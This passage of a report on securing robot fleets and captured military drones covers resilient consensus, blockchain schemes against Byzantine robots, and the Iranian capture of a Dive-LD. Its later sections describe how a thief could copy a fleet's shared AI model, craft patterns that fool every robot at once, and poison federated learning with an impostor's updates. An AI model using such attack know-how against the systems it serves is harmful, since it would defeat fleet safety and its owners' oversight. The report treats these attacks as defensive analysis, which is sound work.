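Strict permissions take a lot of work to maintain. If each of the 500 robots has ten enclaves, and each enclave has its own private key, certificate and permission file, the company has 15,000 files to create and replace. When a developer adds a topic but forgets to update the permissions, the robot may stop working, and the quickest fix is a wildcard permission. Generating the files automatically from one policy helps. So does testing whether a robot can do things it should not, because ordinary tests only show that permitted actions still work.

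The delay from encryption is a smaller problem. Deng and colleagues' method adds 4 milliseconds, in which a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 6 millimetres. The delay repeats each time a message is passed along a chain of robots, so over eight steps the robot would travel about 5 centimetres. That could matter to drones flying in close formation, but would hardly matter to robots on a pavement.

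Losing contact with the server is much more serious. Two robots that meet in a tunnel may need to exchange positions to avoid a collision, and a drone swarm may have to divide up a search area after losing its radio link. As with online certificate checks, neither accepting everything nor refusing everything is a good rule when the server can't be reached.

A middle option is to allow a few kinds of direct message and refuse the rest. Robots in the tunnel could exchange positions and requests to slow down, while still accepting new destinations only from the fleet manager. The server can give each robot, before it leaves the depot, a signed permission to exchange those messages with robots in the same district until midnight. Other robots can check the permission without contacting the server. If somebody steals robot 217 at 10 p.m., though, robots that haven't heard about the theft will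 accept its position messages for another two hours.

*Decentralized Information Flow Control for ROS2* presents a more flexible system called Picaros. It uses attribute-based encryption, in which a robot can read a message only if its key has the required attributes, such as "search team" or "district 4". Picaros has no central component that must approve each message. But a captured robot still has its key, so the owner needs a way to withdraw the key's attributes.

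### Permissions the robot cannot do without

Robot 217 needs permission to look up where to take a parcel, report its location and open a few doors, so a thief gets those permissions too, however carefully the company writes its rules. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2 security protects messages once they enter the communication system, but doesn't establish whether their contents match the robot's physical surroundings.

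Designers can still reduce what the task requires. A robot carrying 12 parcels could receive one address at a time, so that a thief learns one address instead of 12, but the robot would need a network connection at every stop. The apartment building could require a code from the recipient as well as a request from the robot, but this fails if the recipient is out.

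## Captured robots that stay in the group, 2012 to 2026

Suppose a thief copies robot 217's keys, alters its software and puts it back on its route before anyone notices it is missing. Its certificate is valid, its signatures are correct, and it uses only the permissions it already has. But it reports to the other robots that a clear street is blocked. Until the company has a reason to revoke its credentials, the other robots can only compare its reports with their own data.

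A Byzantine robot may be able to disrupt a group without sending messages. Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, simulated guard robots that circle a target. Each guard keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour, which spreads the guards evenly around a ring. The guards don't communicate, so they can't check who their neighbours are, and infiltrators could herd them aside. Two infiltrators opened an average gap of 23.5 per cent of the ring when there were 8 guards, and 6.5 per cent when there were 64. When the guards put twice as much weight on moving apart as on keeping their distance from the target, the infiltrators never opened a gap.

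### Ignoring extreme values

Robots in a group often need to agree on a number, such as a speed or a temperature. Usually, each robot repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' values until all the robots have nearly the same number. But a single Byzantine robot can pull the whole group to any value by reporting that value in every round.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a modified rule called weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR). The designer chooses F, the maximum number of Byzantine robots the group should tolerate. In each round, every robot does the following:

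1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. From the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest of the values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with the values that are left.

Suppose five robots can all hear each other and want to agree on the temperature in a warehouse. Four honest robots measure 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. The fifth is robot 217, which a thief has altered to report 100 every time. With F = 1, the first round goes like this:

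| Robot | Own value | Values it ignores | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| B | 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| D | 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

After a few more rounds, all four are very close to 12. With plain averaging, they would have reached 29.2 after one round and ended up at 100.

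The result still differs from the honest robots' true average of 11.5. A subtler false report shifts the result slightly further from that average. If robot 217 reports 13, robot D keeps that value in the first round because it is no higher than D's own, and the group settles at about 12.1. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the honest robots' values always stay within their starting range, as long as no honest robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours.

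This guarantee is useful when all the robots are measuring the same thing, but less useful when one robot detects something the others can't. If robot 340 is the only one near a flooded underpass, its report is the extreme value, and the others will discard it.

### How many neighbours the filter needs

Because W-MSR discards honest values too, it can stop a group from agreeing even when no robot sends false values. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot receives values from the other three in its own group and from two in the other group. With F = 2, if one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every robot discards both values from the other group, and no robot's value ever changes. Yet the network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five robots.

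LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, (F+1, F+1)-robustness. If there are at most F Byzantine robots in total, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR leads the honest robots to agreement if and only if the network has this property. A network has it if every possible pair of non-overlapping groups of robots passes a test. A pair passes if the robots with at least F+1 neighbours outside their own group include every member of one group, or number at least F+1 across both groups. The eight robots fail because none of them has three neighbours outside its own group.

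*Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* reports that five robots that all hear each other form a (3,2)-robust network, which is more than the (2,2) that F = 1 requires. According to the same presentation, a network stays (r,s)-robust if each new robot connects to at least r+s−1 existing ones, which is three for F = 1 and seven for F = 3.

In a fleet of 500 robots, assuming a limit on the total number of Byzantine robots may be unrealistic. It can be easier to assume that no honest robot has more than F of them as neighbours. Under that assumption, *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that a (2F+1)-robust network is enough. In such a network, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least 2F+1 neighbours outside that group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic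 Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that some 2F-robust networks fail.

All these conditions are easier to meet with fixed machines than with delivery robots, whose neighbours change as they move. A company could have a server apply the filter to reports from the whole fleet, which avoids the connectivity problem as long as the robots have a signal.

### Making false reports expensive

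W-MSR also assumes that each neighbour is a separate robot. If one robot can pose as twenty, the number of its identities can easily exceed F. Swarm researchers have tried to prevent this with a blockchain, a log that every member stores a copy of. Each new block of records includes a hash of the previous block, so nobody can alter an old record without the others noticing. The log can also contain a smart contract, a program that every member runs on the same data.

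*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) used smart contracts to identify and exclude Byzantine robots. This approach clearly outperformed an existing method when such robots were present. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) compared it with plain averaging and W-MSR. Twenty simulated robots wandered over black and white tiles and estimated what share of the floor was white. The correct answer was 75 per cent, but up to seven Byzantine robots always reported zero.

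In the blockchain version, a robot must deposit 40 tokens with each reading. Once the contract has 20 readings, it rejects any that differ from the current estimate by 20 percentage points or more. It then divides all the deposits among the robots whose readings it accepted, so a robot that keeps lying runs short of tokens.

One Byzantine robot distorted plain averaging. W-MSR tolerated a few, but its error rose quickly with more than three. The blockchain version was largely unaffected in the same test. A single robot with forged identities defeated both plain averaging and W-MSR, but it couldn't flood the blockchain version with readings because it had to pay for each one.

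The comparison is somewhat biased towards the blockchain version because Strobel and colleagues measured the error from the estimate of one randomly chosen robot, which could be Byzantine. A Byzantine robot gives its false value under W-MSR but stores the group's shared estimate in the blockchain version. In another test, which stopped as soon as the robots agreed, the blockchain version had a mean error of about 20 percentage points with seven Byzantine robots.

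A company that owns all its robots can also prevent forged identities more simply, by giving each robot a certificate and having the others ignore any message without one. Strobel and colleagues considered a list of trusted keys but rejected it because somebody has to create the list centrally and it prevents unknown robots from joining. Those are good objections for a swarm with many owners, but a delivery company already has a central office and doesn't want unknown robots to join.

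#### Tests with real robots

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, moved the experiment to real wheeled robots called Pi-pucks, which are small. In earlier versions, robots had to solve computing puzzles to add blocks, which uses energy. In this one, a majority of preselected robots had to agree on the log instead. All the robots received free tokens at the start and then at increasingly long intervals, so they came to depend on rewards for accepted readings.

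| Test | Robots | Byzantine robots | Median error (true value 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and simulated | 24 | Up to 9 (37.5%) | Below 2.2 percentage points |
| Real and simulated, no blockchain or filter | 8 to 24 | 25% | Above 6.5 percentage points |
| Simulated, with real robots in groups of up to 24 | 8 to 120 | 25% | Below 3 percentage points |

The log needed little storage or bandwidth. With 120 simulated robots, it grew to 73.6 megabytes in ten hours, and each robot used about 2 kilobytes per second of bandwidth on average. The main drawback was delay, since groups with more Byzantine robots took longer to agree. Blockchains are also too slow for anything that needs a quick reaction, such as avoiding a collision.

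The robots gave false reports in simple ways, either always reporting zero or answering at random. Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that smarter robots could get around the contract.

Every robot in this design stores the whole log so that investigators can reconstruct a mission from a single surviving robot, but a thief can do the same with a stolen one. If a delivery fleet recorded its position reports this way, anyone who stole robot 217 would get the movements of all 500 robots. The company should therefore keep sensitive information off the blockchain or encrypt it so that only headquarters can read it.

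### Voting a robot out

The contract's rules are in the log, so a captor can read how inaccurate a reading the contract will accept. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated robots that exploited this. The 2023 contract accepted readings within 10 percentage points of the group's estimate, and Byzantine robots that always reported 9 points below the estimate pulled it down step by step. The contract also failed when half of the first eight robots were Byzantine. They drove the estimate towards zero, and the contract then rejected the readings of honest robots that joined later.

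Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot decides privately which others look suspicious and submits a list. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can't vote until they have supplied a certain number of acceptable readings.

Requiring ten readings worked much better than requiring one. In the hardest test, a group of 12 honest simulated robots faced Byzantine newcomers, with two more arriving whenever the group removed a robot. With the ten-reading rule, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80 per cent but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. With the one-reading rule, it reached 100 per cent, because newcomers could vote out the honest robots almost at once. Zakir and colleagues also tested four settings with real robots, once each, starting from a group of eight, and the group's size changed much as it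 had in simulation.

The voters also removed some honest robots. One reason is that the detection method treats nearly identical readings as a sign of collusion, but honest robots' readings also become more alike as the group approaches the right answer. Another is that the white tiles were clustered, so honest robots in different places got very different readings.

A waiting period for newcomers doesn't help much against capture, because robot 217 may have been in service for months and already has a vote. The most relevant test started with Byzantine robots in the group. When those robots told only small lies, about a third of the group remained Byzantine, and the estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the true 25 per cent. That error might be acceptable for a pollution survey, but a company shouldn't let such a vote permanently expel a robot. The vote could instead suspend the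 robot until a technician has looked at it. Clones of a captured sensor node could corrupt votes in much the same way as Byzantine robots.

### Hiding the mission from the robot

A captured robot that stays in the group can also learn what the group is planning. Strobel and colleagues briefly describe a 2021 proposal by Castelló Ferrer and colleagues for giving robots a mission without revealing its overall goal. The operator puts the mission into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which one short value at the top commits to everything below.

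Here is how such a tree works for a mission with eight steps.

1. The operator hashes each step, which gives eight hashes.
2. The operator joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. Repeating this gives two and then one, called the root.
3. Every robot receives the root, signed by the operator.
4. The robot responsible for step 3 also receives that step and three other hashes: the hash of step 4, the combined hash of steps 1 and 2, and the combined hash of steps 5 to 8.
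5. To show another robot that step 3 belongs to the mission, it sends the step and those three hashes. The other robot recomputes the root and checks that it matches.

A thief who captures this robot learns step 3 but can't work backwards from the hashes to the other seven steps. They also can't invent a false step, because it would lead to a different root. A proof for a mission with 1,024 steps needs only ten hashes, or 320 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

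The steps must be hard to guess for Strobel and colleagues to be right that nobody can discover the swarm's goals by listening to the robots or capturing one. If each step is a delivery to one of 5,000 known addresses, a captor can hash all 5,000 and see which ones match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each step before hashing it, and giving that number only to the robot that needs it.

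The proof also doesn't show that a robot has done its job. Robot 217 can prove that a delivery was part of the plan and then falsely report that it left the parcel. The method only suits missions that the operator can divide up in advance. If robots have to replan together, for example when a road is closed, they need to know more about each other's tasks.

### Asking the operator before granting more power

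Robots in a mixed group sometimes need to change roles. A robot with a low battery might switch from carrying loads to keeping watch, and later switch back. If the group can approve such changes by itself, a Byzantine robot may be able to get the others to approve it for a more powerful role.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, propose different rules for gaining and losing permissions.

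- **Fewer permissions.** The robot needs signed agreement from enough of the others, which means 7 in a group of 10 or 67 in a group of 100. These numbers allow for just under a third of the group being Byzantine.
- **More permissions, within limits set in advance.** The robot needs the operator's signature. The limits count from the robot's original role, so it can't gain extra power through a series of small changes.
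- **Reserved roles, such as delivering medicines in a hospital.** The operator has to approve each case individually.

The robot also has to report a reason, such as a low battery, signed by the sensor that measured it. Every change goes into a log that an outside auditor can check later.

Qin and colleagues simulated groups of up to 100 robots and tried four kinds of abuse 7,500 times each, and no attempt succeeded. The rules forbid all four kinds by design, so this mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. The comparison with a simpler version that checked only the operator's signature is more informative. That version stopped forged signatures but let through every attempt of the other three kinds, so the limits and the sensor check are also necessary.

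Checking changes that reduce permissions added about 4 milliseconds in a group of 10 and 13 milliseconds in a group of 100. The simulation assumed that the operator replies in about 85 milliseconds, which is realistic for a computer that signs automatically but not for a person who reads the request. To save the operator's time, the system can grant an allowance in advance, which covered about 70 per cent of requests for more permissions.

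Qin and colleagues say their protocol doesn't protect against a stolen operator's key, a compromised authorised sensor or physical capture. They also say it accepts replayed old records, which their tests confirm. They point out that no signature can stop a compromised robot from driving its own motors.

The sensor exclusion matters for robot 217 because its battery sensor is inside the robot. A thief who has the robot may be able to sign both a false battery reading and the request that depends on it. The thief still can't forge the operator's signature to get a reserved role, but could use up whatever the operator has approved in advance. A company that adopts this protocol should approve in advance only what it would accept a thief using.

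### One AI model in 500 robots

A company usually trains and tests one AI model and installs it on every robot in a fleet. A thief who copies the model from a captured robot can study its errors indefinitely without going near the others. If the thief finds that a certain pattern on a wall causes the model to detect an open path, the pattern will probably cause the same error in the other robots, although differences in lighting and camera angle may change the result. The model is therefore a kind of shared secret, and an error in it can become a class break, meaning that one attack works against every robot with that model.

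A model is also harder to replace than a key. The company can issue new keys within hours, but a new model takes time to train and test. The new model may also make the same mistake if the company trains it on the same data.

Copying a model from a captured robot seems feasible if the thief can access its storage or memory. For example, the ONEKEY attack on Nvidia's Jetson computers revealed the key to the encrypted disk, where a robot might keep its model. Researchers have also approximated models they couldn't read by collecting many of their outputs and training a copy to reproduce them. An approximate copy can still be useful to an attacker, because images designed to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, though less reliably.

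The published attacks on Shark, DJI, Hookii and Unitree robots relied on credentials, permissions and software flaws. None used a copied model to mislead other units. Concern about stolen models comes from laboratory research, so it is hard to say how much effort such an attack would take on a working fleet.

#### Why identical models weaken a vote

Filters and votes work best when robots make mistakes independently. Suppose three robots check whether a path is clear, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. If all three use the same model and see the same misleading pattern, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance is close to 1 per cent.

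W-MSR has the same problem. If a pattern on the wall fools four of the five robots in a group, the filter discards the correct value from the fifth. To do this, the thief needs to understand the model the robots share but doesn't need to control any of them.

#### Encrypted and varied models

Disk encryption only delays a captor who has a working robot, whether they want the model or other stored data. The delay is still useful if the company replaces the model often.

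A company can also train several models. If it installs each of five models on 100 robots, a thief who copies one has an exact copy of the model in 100 robots instead of 500. Mixing the models within each working group also makes votes more meaningful. However, some errors will carry over between models, and the company has to test five models instead of one before each release. Using different training data and sensor types should help more than repeating the same training five times.

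A simple independent check may be the most cost-effective safety measure. A bumper or laser rangefinder that stops the robot without using the model can prevent a collision even if the thief knows the model perfectly. It can't prevent mistakes that don't involve obstacles, such as accepting a false address label.

### False lessons in shared learning

In federated learning, robots train one model together, so a captured robot can influence the model that all the others use. Sabo and colleagues had an impostor join such training with a stolen key and recorded how the server reacted at each step.

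Five computers were training a model together when the team forced one off the Wi-Fi network. The server recorded this as an ordinary dropout. About a minute later, an impostor connected using the missing computer's stolen key. The server accepted the impostor, sent it the current model and used its updates in the next two rounds without raising an alarm. The impostor therefore got a copy of the model without having to extract it from a drone.

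The server rejected the impostor while the genuine computer was still connected, because it allows only one connection per key at a time. This protection works only while the genuine computer stays online. A standard protection against forged disconnection messages would have made the first step of the attack harder, but the Wi-Fi network lacked it.

Sabo and colleagues didn't test how hard it is to steal a key or measure how much harm false updates could do. The model kept improving during the two rounds in which the impostor took part. The accuracy losses they report came from disconnecting honest computers. In the worst case, the final accuracy was 39.6 per cent instead of 55.4 per cent.

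#### Screening the updates

The server can filter updates much as W-MSR filters temperatures. Suppose five robots propose changes of +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, +0.3 and −9 to one number in the model. The plain average is −1.64, which would seriously damage the model. If the server discards the highest and lowest proposals, the average of the rest is about +0.17. The server can also limit the size of each robot's update so that one robot out of 500 can't outweigh the others. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) applies the blockchain approach to the same problem.

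Screening is less reliable when robots have different experiences. In one of Sabo and colleagues' tests, 59 per cent of one computer's images belonged to a single category, and that computer was the group's main source of examples of it. Its honest updates may look very different from the rest, so a strict filter could discard them and leave the model worse at recognising that category. A lenient filter would keep them but also accept small false updates, as the 2023 contract accepted lies of 9 percentage points.

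The company can add a check that doesn't depend on comparing robots with each other. Before installing a new model, it can test the model on a private set of images, including some of rare and dangerous situations, and reject it if the results get worse. This will catch general damage and many specific errors, but it can miss a weakness that appears only with a pattern known to the attacker. The test images should stay at headquarters so that nobody can get them from a captured robot.

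A robot that reconnects after an unexplained gap in contact should also pass a fresh check before the server accepts its updates. Attestation from a good security chip would stop an impostor who has only a copied key, but it may not stop a thief who has the robot itself and shows it false scenes, because the robot's software is still genuine even though it is learning from false data.

The company should keep old versions of the model and a record of which robots contributed to each, so that if it later discovers that robot 217 was captured, it can tell which versions include that robot's updates. If it knows that the robot disappeared on Tuesday night, it can go back to Tuesday's model and retrain without robot 217. If the thief returned the robot before anyone noticed it was missing, the company won't know how far back to go.

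## Military robots lost to an adversary, 2011 to 2026

An enemy who captures a military robot may have a laboratory and years to study it. Outsiders can usually confirm a capture because captors often publish photographs, but it is much harder to check what the captor learned.

### Iran's first captures

In December 2011 Iran obtained a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iranian officials claimed their forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) reports that President Barack Obama publicly asked for the drone back. Iran later claimed to have reverse-engineered it, and it unveiled models that appeared to draw heavily on the Sentinel's design.

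Photographs can show that Iran copied the drone's shape, but not whether it also copied the sensors, the software or the materials that make the drone hard to see on radar.

In 2022 Iran twice tried to capture Saildrones, uncrewed sailing craft that the US Navy used in the region. On 29 August an Iranian vessel tried to tow one away in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter. EurAsian Times reports that Iranian forces pulled two more out of the water in the Red Sea on 1 September and released them the next day, after two American destroyers intervened. It attributes the Red Sea seizure to the Iranian Navy, while TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* attributes it to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a separate branch of Iran's armed forces.

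The US Navy recovered both craft after a night, but that is long enough to copy cryptographic keys from poorly protected electronics, so both craft would have needed new keys.

### Wreckage in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have recovered large numbers of each other's crashed and jammed drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service raised the alarm after satellite terminals were found in early summer 2025 in the debris of Shahed drones, an Iranian design that Russia uses for long-range attacks. The terminals connected the drones to their operators, which allowed precise strikes hundreds of kilometres inside Ukraine. Ukraine learned early from the wreckage that Russian drones were starting to depend on a service that an American company could switch off.

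Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that around the end of 2025, Ukrainian engineers found explosives wired to a Starlink terminal on a Russian Molniya drone. Booby traps endanger anyone who finds the wreck, and a trained engineer may disarm them. But Russian units were using these terminals without permission and could hardly ask SpaceX to deactivate a lost one, so explosives may have been the only protection they could add.

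The United States has also copied a foreign drone. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) describes how the Arizona company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered the Shahed-136 to design an attack drone. The US military had a squadron of these drones by December 2025. This is better evidence of successful copying than Iran's claims about the RQ-170, because the United States deployed its copy and acknowledged the source. However, copying a drone's design doesn't give anyone control of the original drones.

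### The Dive-LD in the Strait of Hormuz

On 8 September 2026 the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured an American underwater vehicle at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The vehicle, a Dive-LD made by the defence company Anduril, is about 5.8 metres long, weighs nearly three tonnes and can work for about ten days without returning to base. Each one may cost around $2.5 million, according to *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026), which bases the figure on reporting from 2024.

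In 2026, Iran said it had captured a US submarine drone in the Strait of Hormuz. Ali and Brock (*Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) could not independently verify Iran's claims that day. Sutton (*Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, 2026) matched the Iranian images to Anduril's Dive-LD, and Anduril later confirmed the loss.

The two sides disagree about how Iran got the vehicle. The Revolutionary Guards described a complex intelligence operation. Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Vincent that the vehicle had been "essentially dead in the water for more than a day". Binnie notes in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* that the Guards had announced an attack on an American uncrewed submarine on 6 September but did not link it to the capture. Going by the dates,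 that attack could have caused the malfunction, but this is speculation.

#### What the United States and Anduril said about the loss

Hawkins said the vehicle was an older model that had gathered no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. An Anduril spokesperson called it attritable, which the company defines as designed for dangerous places "where loss of the vehicle is an expected possibility". Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said it had already worked for thousands of hours over several months.

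Both had reasons to play down the loss, but their statements are specific enough to be useful. Iran got a recent American vehicle in good condition, though without a secret sonar if their statements are accurate. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that Iranian engineers could definitely reverse-engineer its mechanical systems. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy thought it could help Iran improve its own designs. TWZ notes that Iran could also share it with Russia or China, which would be interested in its limits as well as its capabilities.

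*Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, suggested that the capture could expose navigation data and intelligence about the seabed. That is plausible because the vehicle had been surveying the area, but on 22 September Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026) reported that Iran had not yet begun reverse-engineering it.

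| Part of the vehicle | Public statements |
|---|---|
| Sonar and radar | None of it classified, according to Central Command |
| Data it had collected | None of it sensitive, according to Central Command; possibly navigation data and seabed intelligence, according to Press TV |
| Machinery | Iran can copy it, according to Clark |
| Software | It has built-in defences, according to Clark |
| Cryptographic keys | None |
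| Whether the vehicle erased anything | None |

In their statements, Central Command, Anduril and the Revolutionary Guards did not mention the vehicle's keys or say whether Iran had read its software. Clark, an outside analyst, said the vehicle had built-in defences but did not explain what they were. Hawkins's denial covered only sonar, radar and collected data, which leaves open whether the vehicle carried encryption equipment, or maps and instructions loaded before launch.

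If erasing a vehicle's keys depends on its main computer, a malfunction that leaves it drifting can also prevent the erasure. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked online that the vehicle was "still blinking" when Iran picked it up. If that was true, it still had power, and perhaps keys in its working memory. A separate tamper-sensing chip with its own battery could still erase the keys if the main computer failed, but nobody has said whether this vehicle had one.

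If the Navy knew about the malfunction when it happened, it had more than a day to cancel the vehicle's credentials before Iran captured it, so the exposure window could have been zero. But radio barely works underwater, so operators expect a submerged vehicle to be silent for long periods. TWZ infers that American forces had lost track of the vehicle because they did not destroy it before or during the capture.

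### Protecting the secrets or leaving them at home

The US Department of Defense has two policies that apply to equipment an enemy might capture. It uses anti-tamper measures to try to keep a captor from understanding the important technology inside, and attritable design to try to leave little inside worth studying.

#### Anti-tamper policy

Anti-tamper means engineering that stops or delays an adversary trying to exploit critical technology in a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last changed in 2020, sets the policy for protecting "critical program information", the parts of a system that give American forces a technical advantage, such as an algorithm or special hardware. The department's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) covers how to identify and protect this information during research, development and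 testing, when designers can still change the equipment.

DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the university that trains the department's buyers, includes these factors:

- **Consequence.** How much military advantage would the United States lose if an adversary learned the information, and how much time and money would it take to regain that advantage?
- **Exposure.** How likely is an adversary to get the equipment, through loss in battle or export?

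By the first measure, an AI model that recognises mines from sonar echoes could need more protection than a key, because it is much harder to replace.

The directives do not show how well this protection works, and the department keeps many of its methods secret so that captors cannot learn them. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that deciding which technologies were critical was subjective, and that adding protection could raise costs and delay programmes. In 2008 it reported that the department still lacked common direction for carrying out the policy. These public audits are old and concern how the department manages the policy, so they can't show whether Iran could read the Dive-LD's software.

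#### Attritable design

Anduril argues for attritable design on the grounds that robots should go where the Navy would rather not send people, and that the Navy should expect to lose some. The argument is convincing if only the hardware is counted. A navy that had 200 vehicles at $2.5 million each and lost four a year would lose $10 million a year, or 2 per cent of what the fleet cost.

If all 200 vehicles in a $500 million fleet share a key, the first capture could expose the whole fleet. A low price makes a vehicle easier to replace, but its secrets are just as useful to a captor. It may also increase the danger, since the owner will buy more vehicles and risk them more freely, which gives an adversary more units to study. Binnie reports that in June 2024 Anduril announced a factory that would raise its capacity from 12 Dive-LDs a year to 200. At the higher rate, a flaw common to all of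 them would affect far more vehicles.

An attritable vehicle can also need anti-tamper protection. Its owner expects to lose it, so designers have to protect or remove any critical information on board. Removal is safer where the mission allows it. A vehicle that maps the seabed can carry a commercial sonar instead of a secret one if the commercial one is good enough, but it still needs navigation software.

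#### Encryption equipment that a force may lose

Keys and encryption devices come under separate rules from the NSA. Two of the agency's public categories are useful for robots.

A **controlled cryptographic item** is an encryption device that is unclassified when no key is loaded, but that users must track and account for individually. A **cryptographic high-value product** contains only unclassified parts and algorithms. Without a key, it is not a controlled cryptographic item, so it needs less strict handling. This makes it suitable for a drone that may not return. Anyone who captures the drone can study the cipher, but the cipher was already public, much as Kerckhoffs recommended in 1883.

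These categories mainly describe the device without its key. Once a user loads a secret key, the device needs protection suited to that key. A drone with a high-value product can therefore still expose its group's messages if it holds a key the group shares. Its owner can limit the loss by loading only the keys for the current mission, which would also have helped the crew of the EP-3. The public categories do not show what equipment the Dive-LD carried.

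### Cutting off thousands of Starlink terminals

The fullest public account of a military fleet losing its credentials comes from Ukraine in early 2026. Russia had obtained terminals, mostly through intermediaries but also from captured drones. By January, it was fitting them to its own drones in large numbers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said these drones flew low, resisted jamming and could be controlled in real time over long distances.

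Ukraine could not block the Russian terminals because it had no complete list of them, and switching off Starlink nationwide would have cut off its own army. Its government therefore decided to allow only registered terminals, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. Soldiers registered through DELTA, a secure military system. Civilians had to visit a public service centre, and businesses could use a government website.

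Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that SpaceX also made terminals shut down above 90 kilometres per hour, so that they would be useless on fast attack drones. This speed limit did not require knowing who owned a terminal, but it could not stop soldiers from using terminals on slower drones or in trenches.

#### The effect on Russian forces

*Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals on 5 February. The Institute for the Study of War dates the blocking to 1 February, perhaps because a speed limit came first.

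Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called the Starlink shutdown a disaster for Russia and said assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an interest in saying so, but Russian commentators complained too. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Moscow politician who described "a hellish mess". Reuters could not immediately determine how many terminals had lost service (*Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says*, 2026).

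In the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Special IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), American military and intelligence officials gave a more measured assessment, concluding that the loss of thousands of terminals had significantly but temporarily degraded Russian capabilities. The report also states that Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres in and around Dnipropetrovsk between January and March, more than at any time since late 2022. It doesn't attribute that gain to the cut-off, and Russian forces had other causes of confusion. On 10 February, for example, Russia's internet regulator slowed Telegram, a messaging app that Russian soldiers used.

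Russia also adapted quickly. According to OSW, Beskrestnov said on 9 February that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites and was making more use of mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. Analysts told RFE/RL that Russian drones could still operate without Starlink, though more slowly and less accurately. The cut-off therefore gave Ukraine a temporary advantage, and how long it lasted depended on how good Russia's substitutes were.

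#### The effect on unregistered Ukrainians

The rule cut off Ukrainians who had not registered in time, including some soldiers. The first list included terminals submitted by the end of 3 February. After that, officials updated it once a day, and users could wait up to 48 hours for a connection. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* acknowledged queues at service centres, many of which were running on backup power after Russian strikes. Users could not check whether their terminal was on the list.

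OSW reports, again from Beskrestnov, that most Ukrainian users had managed to register and that the change caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems. A soldier quoted by TWZ confirmed that some unregistered military terminals had stopped working. Two days without a connection could be dangerous for a unit at the front. A force that plans an allow-list in peacetime can avoid much of this disruption by registering each terminal before issuing it.

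The ministry declined to say who would run the list, whether SpaceX could see it or how owners could appeal. That secrecy makes the list harder for Russia to attack, but outsiders can't judge how well Ukraine protects it. Anyone able to edit the list could remove Ukrainian terminals or add Russian ones.

#### Getting back onto the list

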